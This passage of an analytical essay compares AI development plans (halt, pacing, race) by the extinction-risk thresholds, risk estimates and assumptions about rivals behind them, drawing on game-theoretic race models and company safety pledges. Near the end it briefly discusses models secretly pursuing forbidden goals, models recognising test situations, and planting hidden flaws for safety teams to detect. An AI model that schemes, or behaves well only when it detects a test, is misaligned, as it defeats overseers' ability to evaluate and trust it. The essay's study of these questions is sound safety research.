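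These results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and 40% risks, the three companies and the year of allowable delay from its example. He worked out how productive safety research would have to be for a 12-month pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. He writes that his numbers are implications of the example, not estimates. If full speed carried only a 10% risk, the same method would set the cap at about 0.12% a month per company instead of 1.6%. The results also assume that safety knowledge gained from early models still applies to stronger ones. If half of it did not, the learn-first policy would need research to be more productive than Gan assumed. He does not model cheating or how a rival would respond.

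The model therefore cannot show that learning first would reduce the risk to 8%, but it does show that a government cannot safely promise both a strict cap on risk and a short delay until it knows how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Dario Amodei also wants to use extra time for safety, but he describes the goal in words rather than numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not ask companies to stop training. He wants them to admit permanent evaluators, then democratic countries to coordinate, and finally a global arrangement to include authoritarian governments as far as possible. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

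*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers and governments can change the chance that AI leads to disaster, unlike the odds of a dice roll, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. Amodei writes that they can never reduce the risk to zero, but can make it "very small" with the right choices. He is right that the probability depends on what people do. But someone still has to decide when it is small enough to go ahead, and "very small" could mean 1% or one in a million.

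The law he proposes would leave part of that decision to an agency. According to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an article on the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. An agency would also set capability levels that models may not exceed without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't suggest what those levels should be. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a similar arrangement for AI that automates AI research. Companies would move resources to safety or to ordinary uses of AI once the automation passed a threshold.

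Amodei would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work, and the agency could extend the wait. This is the same mechanism as the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, but at most a third as long unless extended. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled but could advance when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

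Amodei's fear of rivals limits how far he would slow AI development. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft so that China does not overtake the US during a slowdown. He also opposes a pause because he thinks AI has great benefits and can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

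In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how he would find out if it wasn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every country. These are fair requests. Unless Amodei says what evidence would count against safety, the promise to stop could allow almost any level of risk.

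### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this unconditional pledge. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, so it could keep developing a model it considered inadequately protected because another company was close behind.

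Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat without being required to. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then. It is also testing a 14-day delay before it uses a new leading model to make the next generation more capable. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Six weeks is also much shorter than the year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

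Google DeepMind has promised to pause development or release if its safeguards cannot adequately manage the risks it has identified. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) lists this commitment but found no public, quantitative safety plan from the company. It found no strategy from Meta for preventing an existential catastrophe. Google DeepMind's pledge appears stronger than Anthropic's current one because it does not mention a lead over rivals, but the company decides what counts as adequate.

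### Race plans

The best-known case for an American race to superintelligence is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also co-wrote the paper on growth and existential risk. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States must get there before China. He thinks the problem of controlling an AI much smarter than its makers is unsolved but solvable, and he accepts that failure could be catastrophic. He wants a comfortable American lead partly so that developers have time for safety, and the AI Futures Project would similarly use that lead to slow down. But he does not say what probability of extinction should make the United States stop even if China were about to catch up.

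*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, aims for American dominance in AI. It would remove regulations that slow companies down, speed up the construction of data centres and export American AI to allies. It also calls for the government to test whether advanced models threaten national security, and for research on how to understand and control them. It doesn't estimate the risk of extinction or set a level of risk at which development should slow.

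President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Taken literally, that would justify any risk short of certain extinction, but a slogan is poor evidence of how much risk he would accept. His administration has accepted some checks, and Amodei says that a White House accord with AI companies recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. China was no more receptive to Amodei's essay. Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which described the essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

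| Plan | Estimate of the risk | Stated limit | Condition for going ahead | Assumption about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares (halt) | Near-certain extinction with present methods | No number | None at present; they want a worldwide ban | A rival that built superintelligence would die too |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute treaty (halt) | Unacceptable on every course except a halt | No number | Development no longer threatens catastrophe | The US and China can agree and verify compliance |
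| Statement on Superintelligence (halt) | No number | No number | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Does not say how to bind them |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A (pacing) | About 15% if governments follow the plan | No number | Slow development that other countries can verify | The US and China can agree on a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, US rules (pacing) | In its example, 75% at full speed and 40% under a cap | For example, 1% per company per month | Outside assessors put the risk below the cap | China needs about a year to catch up if the US halts |
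| Amodei (pacing) | People can make it "very small" | No number | Adequate safeguards, confirmed by outside evaluators | Authoritarian states must not get there first |
| Aschenbrenner (race) | Failure could be catastrophic | No number | A lead large enough to leave time for safety | China will race, and winning would be decisive |
| White House AI Action Plan (race) | No estimate | No number | None | The US must stay ahead |

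## How much of the disagreement between plans the threshold explains

The choice between a halt and a race depends on four inputs: how much risk of extinction someone would tolerate, how dangerous AI would be if somebody built it now, how quickly delay would make it safer, and what rivals would do. Few of the plans state a limit on risk, so unstated differences in tolerance may explain why they disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares may want a halt because they would accept almost no chance of extinction, and Aschenbrenner may want a race because he would accept a large one. Differences in the other three inputs could also explain the disagreement. Changing one input at a time shows which of them can turn a halt into a race.

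### The estimate and the threshold

The table compares three estimates of the risk with four thresholds, assuming there are no rivals and the only choice is between building advanced AI now and never building it. The lowest threshold, three in a million, is the limit Buck attributed to Compton. Jones's planner would accept a risk of about 5% for faster growth alone and about 30% if AI also halved mortality, both at a curvature of 2. Bostrom's break-even risk for people alive now is 97%.

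| Estimated risk | Threshold of 3 in a million | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 30% | Threshold of 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Stop | Go | Go | Go |
| 10% | Stop | Stop | Go | Go |
| 95% | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go |

Someone who would accept a 5% risk of extinction and someone who would accept 30% would disagree about whether to build advanced AI only if the risk is between those figures, such as 10%. Both would stop at 95% and proceed at 0.1%, as would anyone without an extremely high or low threshold.

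Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain with present methods, so their plan is weak evidence of how much risk they would tolerate. Jensen Huang's confidence that AI will not end humanity is equally weak evidence of his own tolerance. Two people who put the risk at 0.1% and 95% could share any threshold between those figures and still support opposite plans.

A difference in thresholds matters most among moderately worried people, such as the researchers who gave the median answer of 10%.

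### What delay would achieve

The table leaves out the option of waiting. Under the launch rule p = m/(m + r), people with the same values and the same risk estimate can disagree about r, the rate at which research lowers the risk. Suppose two people care mainly about those alive now, so that m is 2.5% a year, and both put the risk of launching today at 10%. One thinks research lowers the risk by 10% a year, so her limit is 20% and she would launch. The other thinks it lowers the risk by 50% a year, which puts his limit at about 5%, so he would wait 18 months.

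This input, too, changes the decision mainly at moderate levels of risk. Both people would launch at a risk of 0.1% and wait at 95%, though she would wait 16 years and he would wait six. People who agree on a halt may therefore disagree about how long it should last and how much people now alive would lose as a result.

People who propose plans are more open about this disagreement than about their thresholds. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets no date for ending the halt, which makes sense if nobody knows how long the missing research would take. Someone who adopted Amodei's view of safety research in place of the institute's could switch from a halt plan to a pacing plan without accepting a higher probability of extinction.

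### A rival who would build it anyway

Now suppose that another project is also trying to build superintelligence, and that whoever finishes first settles the outcome for everyone. Our project would finish first if we continued, and has a 10% chance of causing extinction. If we stopped, the rival would finish with probability 0.8, and its less careful project has a 20% chance of causing extinction. Stopping alone leaves a risk of

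0.8 × 20% = **16%**.

Continuing leaves a 10% risk of extinction. Someone who wants the lowest possible risk should continue, even if their threshold is three in a million. They would prefer a world where nobody builds superintelligence, but stopping unilaterally would not produce that world.

Next suppose that both sides can agree to an enforced halt, with a 5% chance that the rival cheats and finishes in secret. The risk is then 0.05 × 20%, or **1%**, and the same person should stop. Their values and their estimates of both projects are the same as before, and the only change is that the rival can now be held to an agreement.

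A halt can be safer than going ahead even if enforcement is far from perfect. With these figures, the halt is safer if the chance of successful cheating is below 50%. If a secret project were more dangerous, with a 50% chance of causing extinction, the chance of successful cheating would have to be below 20%.

The argument for continuing depends on our project being safer than the rival's. If both carried a 20% risk, stopping would leave 16% and continuing would leave 20%. The argument fails at the estimates that Yudkowsky and Soares favour. If our project had a 95% chance of killing everyone, stopping would reduce the risk to 80% even if the rival's project were certain to cause extinction if completed, because the rival might never finish. They can therefore recommend stopping without settling whether the rival would stop too.

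A good objection to the argument for continuing is that if every rival follows it, their reasoning creates the race. The other project may believe that its own risk is 10% and ours is 20%, in which case at least one side is wrong but both go ahead. The rival's 0.8 chance of finishing may also depend on what we do. If it is hurrying mainly because it fears us, and our stopping would cut that chance to 0.4, stopping would leave a risk of only 8%, compared with 10% if we continue. Competition may also make our own project more dangerous. If we had to skip so many precautions that our risk rose from 10% to 17%, stopping would again be better.

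The reply shows that a country should not treat its rival's behaviour as fixed, but not that the rival would slow down. A country that wrongly assumed its rival would slow down would face the full 16%.

A race can also hide differences in thresholds. To see this, suppose a rival's success would leave us no better off than we are today. The thresholds then lead to these choices:

| Threshold | Rival free to build | Enforced halt available |
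|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | Go | Stop |
| 5% | Go | Stop |
| 30% | Go | Go |
| 97% | Go | Go |

Under the break-even rule, a threshold of 30% means that success would make the future 1.43 times as valuable as the present. Going ahead at a 10% risk is then worth 1.29 times the present, compared with 0.99 for the halt. Someone with a threshold of 5% would choose the halt, because they expect 0.95 from going ahead. Going ahead is the better choice only for thresholds above about 9%.

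While the rival is free to build, all four people support the same policy, and each can truthfully say that stopping alone would make things worse. If a workable treaty became available, they would split into two groups. People who had seemed to object only that a treaty couldn't be enforced might then oppose it anyway.

### How much risk competition adds

The rival example uses fixed risks, but competitors can choose how careful to be. Economists and philosophers have modeled that choice in several ways, generally assuming that moving faster or taking less care helps a developer win, while a catastrophe harms everyone, whoever causes it.

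*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

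A team with no competitors would choose complete safety, because caution would cost it nothing. If no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, competition raises the probability of disaster to

1 − μ/(e × n),

or to zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

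Enmity means that a team may not have a single threshold. In this model, a team's enmity, e, is also the highest risk it would run to prevent a perfectly safe rival from winning. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it would prefer a 90% chance of disaster to certain defeat. Without a rival, the same team would take no risk. Someone who says that the United States must win at almost any cost may therefore accept very little risk for the benefits of AI, but a very high risk to stop China from building it first.

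Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models competitors who value winning differently. Each chooses how recklessly to develop a technology, and a catastrophe occurs if any of them passes an unknown danger point. In every equilibrium in which players do not randomise, they all choose the same level of recklessness, because a player more careful than the most reckless one would lose ground without making the world safer. Which levels can last depends only on the values of the player most willing to take risks.

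In a worked example of Polborn's formula, two players compete, the probability of catastrophe rises in step with their recklessness, and a player with a 10% stronger system wins 72% of the time. The more reckless player would accept at most a 9% risk of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into certain victory, and the other at most 1%. Yet in the safest equilibrium, both run a 19% risk. Either would have been better off with certain defeat and no risk of catastrophe, and a developer with no competitor would have taken no risk.

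This is strong evidence against inferring thresholds from behavior, at least if real competition resembles the model. The two players behave identically even though their limits differ by a factor of nine, and an observer would overestimate how much risk both of them accept.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Splitting the industry into more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from her policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms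 "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Individual nations may be in a similar position. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that investors facing great uncertainty should normally wait, but the United States and China are speeding up even though they acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. His explanation is that each is trying to pre-empt the other.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and respond. Both advance at the same speed until they choose to stop permanently. The danger depends on the frontier, which is the more advanced firm's technology, and ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier ends up no lower than where a firm with no active competitor would stop, and no higher than where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its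 rival was about to quit.

With the parameters of one of the paper's illustrations, the accumulated risk is 44% at the lower point and 78% at the upper one. In one equilibrium, both firms continue to the upper point. If they could bind each other to advance together and stop at the point best for both, they would stop at a risk of 22%. Slow or unreliable information makes the outcome worse. If each firm learns too late that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens if each thinks its rival is probably too irrational to stop.

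*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the AI Futures Project's example. Three companies choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. When they race, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, development takes 69 months and carries a 4.1% risk.

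Gan attributes the gap to two causes: each company wants to win the prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The contest for the prize explains 65% of the gap if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that risk is 25%. These figures are averages over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

| Model | Chosen alone or under a common rule | Chosen in competition |
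|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, two teams | 0% alone | 50% |
| Polborn, example above | 0% alone | 19% |
| Fudenberg and Koh, example above | 44% alone, 22% together | 78% |
| Gan, three companies | 4.1% under a common rule | 75% |

These percentages are illustrations, not measurements of the real AI race. The zeros exaggerate the effect of competition because a lone developer in the models behind them has no reason to hurry, while a real one might want profits or cures sooner. Gan also fitted the strength of competition so that companies would choose the speed he had assumed. His model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce that speed, but not that it does. When the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition in his model can produce that speed.

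### When restraint can spread

The models differ on some ways to reduce the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that more competitors make the race riskier. Polborn finds that the race is most dangerous with two competitors, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. Polborn worked on both papers, so the difference comes from the assumptions. Merging AI companies might help or hurt, depending on how likely a small advantage is to decide the race.

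*Racing to the Precipice* and *Racing to Ruin* also disagree about whether better information makes a race safer. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give no risk if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. Those teams choose their level of safety once, so knowing that a rival is close behind can only make them less careful. In *Racing to Ruin*, better information usually helps, because firms can see a rival stop and then stop too. Publishing how capable each company's AI is may therefore do harm unless companies can also verify that others have slowed down.

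In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and danger begins only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each can slow down in its own interest. At intermediate levels of danger, the same firms may race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other.

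Suppose, in the model's units, that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard is constant once technology gets ahead of safety, firms can sustain a slowdown only if the hazard is at least 0.5, and a race only if it is at most 1. At a hazard of 0.9, one pair of firms could race while an identical pair, with the same values and beliefs about the danger, slowed down. Raising the firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.4 to 1.1 would end the race even if they cared only about profit.

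Hidden progress makes cooperation harder, because a firm can build up a lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of danger, a slowdown may be impossible to sustain if detection takes longer than a certain time. The model assumes that safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, so it leaves out one of the main reasons for slowing down, which is to do more safety research.

One company can still have some influence on its own. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm convincingly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Rules that don't restrict speed also have limited effect. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would cut the racing risk from 75% to about 54%. Gan expects that the September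 2026 White House accord won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

### What divides real supporters of different plans

The clearest disagreement about the acceptable risk is between Bostrom and Häggström. According to Häggström, Bostrom has not retreated from his view that premature superintelligence is substantially likely to cause extinction. But Bostrom's paper mostly favours an early launch, and Häggström calls such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström's objections about future generations and consent would lower the acceptable risk or forbid taking it on others' behalf, and neither depends on a different p(doom).

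Even this example does not isolate the effect of the threshold. Bostrom does not defend the person-affecting view as his considered position, and the length of the pause he recommends depends heavily on how fast safety improves. Häggström's complaint about Amodei is different and concerns instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off. Amodei thinks that people who do not build AI systems every day put too much trust in such tidy arguments. Häggström wants him to explain what he has seen in the laboratory that makes the danger smaller. Häggström therefore disagrees with Bostrom mainly about values and with Amodei largely about the estimate of the risk.

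People with very different estimates can also support the same plan. Hinton puts the probability of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Soares thinks extinction is nearly certain with present methods, but both want a ban on superintelligence. Soares would support a ban at almost any threshold. Hinton would need a lower threshold, or would need to believe that waiting would make AI safer without too great a sacrifice. Musk and Amodei also both support a slower pace, but their estimates cover different outcomes, and they might disagree about when it was safe enough to proceed.

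Many supporters of different plans name rivals as the main issue, as Aschenbrenner does in *Situational Awareness*. A philosophy teacher's post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), quotes him calling an international safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks that when the race is close, either side could too easily break out of an agreement and win. *Against Racing to AGI* maintains that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, is viable, would carry much smaller risks, and would still deliver most of the benefits expected from racing. The two positions differ over whether an agreement would work and what a country would lose by relying on one, so someone with a 5% threshold for extinction risk could hold either.

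At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. In the exchange that Fudenberg and Koh quote, he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. This partly answers thezvi's later question of whether Amodei would support a pause that bound everyone, though nobody asked him how long it should last. It also seems to conflict with his September description of a pause as "undesirable" as well as infeasible. He may have changed his mind, or meant a short pause in January and a longer one in September.

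People may have reasons to talk about rivals instead of thresholds. An executive sounds more responsible saying that China would build superintelligence anyway than saying that he would accept a 20% risk of killing everyone. Someone can also support common rules without having a low threshold. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita observes in UChicago Harris that firms may want such rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Other critics suspect that regulation would mainly protect the profits of established companies. The public arguments therefore probably understate how much the thresholds behind the plans differ.

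### What would settle each dispute

Nobody can observe the probability that AI would cause extinction if it were built now, but experiments on existing systems can change an estimate of it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and has a threshold of 30%. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the next generation of models will secretly pursue forbidden goals despite the best available training if AI is on course to kill everyone, and a 20% chance if it is not. Seeing such behaviour should raise her estimate to 33%, which is enough to change her decision.

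Someone who starts at 95% and accepts the same two probabilities should drop to about 70% if the models behave well. He would still want to stop, so changing his mind would take several good results. Both people should commit to their predictions before the experiment, since either could explain away an unwelcome result afterwards. Häggström points to growing evidence that models recognise their situation, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. The most useful experiments would therefore be those a model could not distinguish from ordinary use.

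Nobody has measured how quickly delay lowers the risk. Amodei thinks safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism but doesn't think it gives regulators a figure on which to base a rule.

A developer could start by keeping one model's capabilities fixed for a year. Outsiders would plant hidden flaws in copies of the model, and safety teams would try to find and remove them. If the teams missed 40% of the flaws at first and 20% after six months, that would suggest a halving time of about six months, at least for flaws of that kind. Repeating the test on a stronger model would show how much of the improvement carried over. Real dangers might be harder to find than planted ones, so the estimate would probably be optimistic. If the teams made no progress even on planted flaws, the case for a short pause would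 be much weaker.

Before agreeing to a halt, countries could test how well they would catch a rival cheating. One side would try to hide a large group of AI chips or a training run, and inspectors from the other side would try to find it. The detection rate would show whether the chance of successful cheating was closer to 5% or 50%, and the time to detection would show how large a lead a cheat could build. More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, according to Fudenberg and Koh. An American slowdown of a few months would provide evidence about China's response. If Chinese companies kept the same pace while losing access to new American methods, that would support Aschenbrenner's fears about their intentions but weaken those about their speed.

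Some thresholds for acceptable risk depend partly on facts, though no experiment can determine how much weight someone should give future generations. Much of the case for a high limit comes from medical benefits, and less capable AI might deliver those first. If it halved mortality, superintelligence could not provide that gain again. Under Jones's model with a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk for faster growth alone would then be about 4%, compared with 29% for faster growth and halved mortality together.

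An enforceable halt would reveal more about people's thresholds than their current statements do, because anyone who still wanted to build superintelligence could no longer argue that a rival would otherwise build it first. They would have to argue that the benefits justify the risk.
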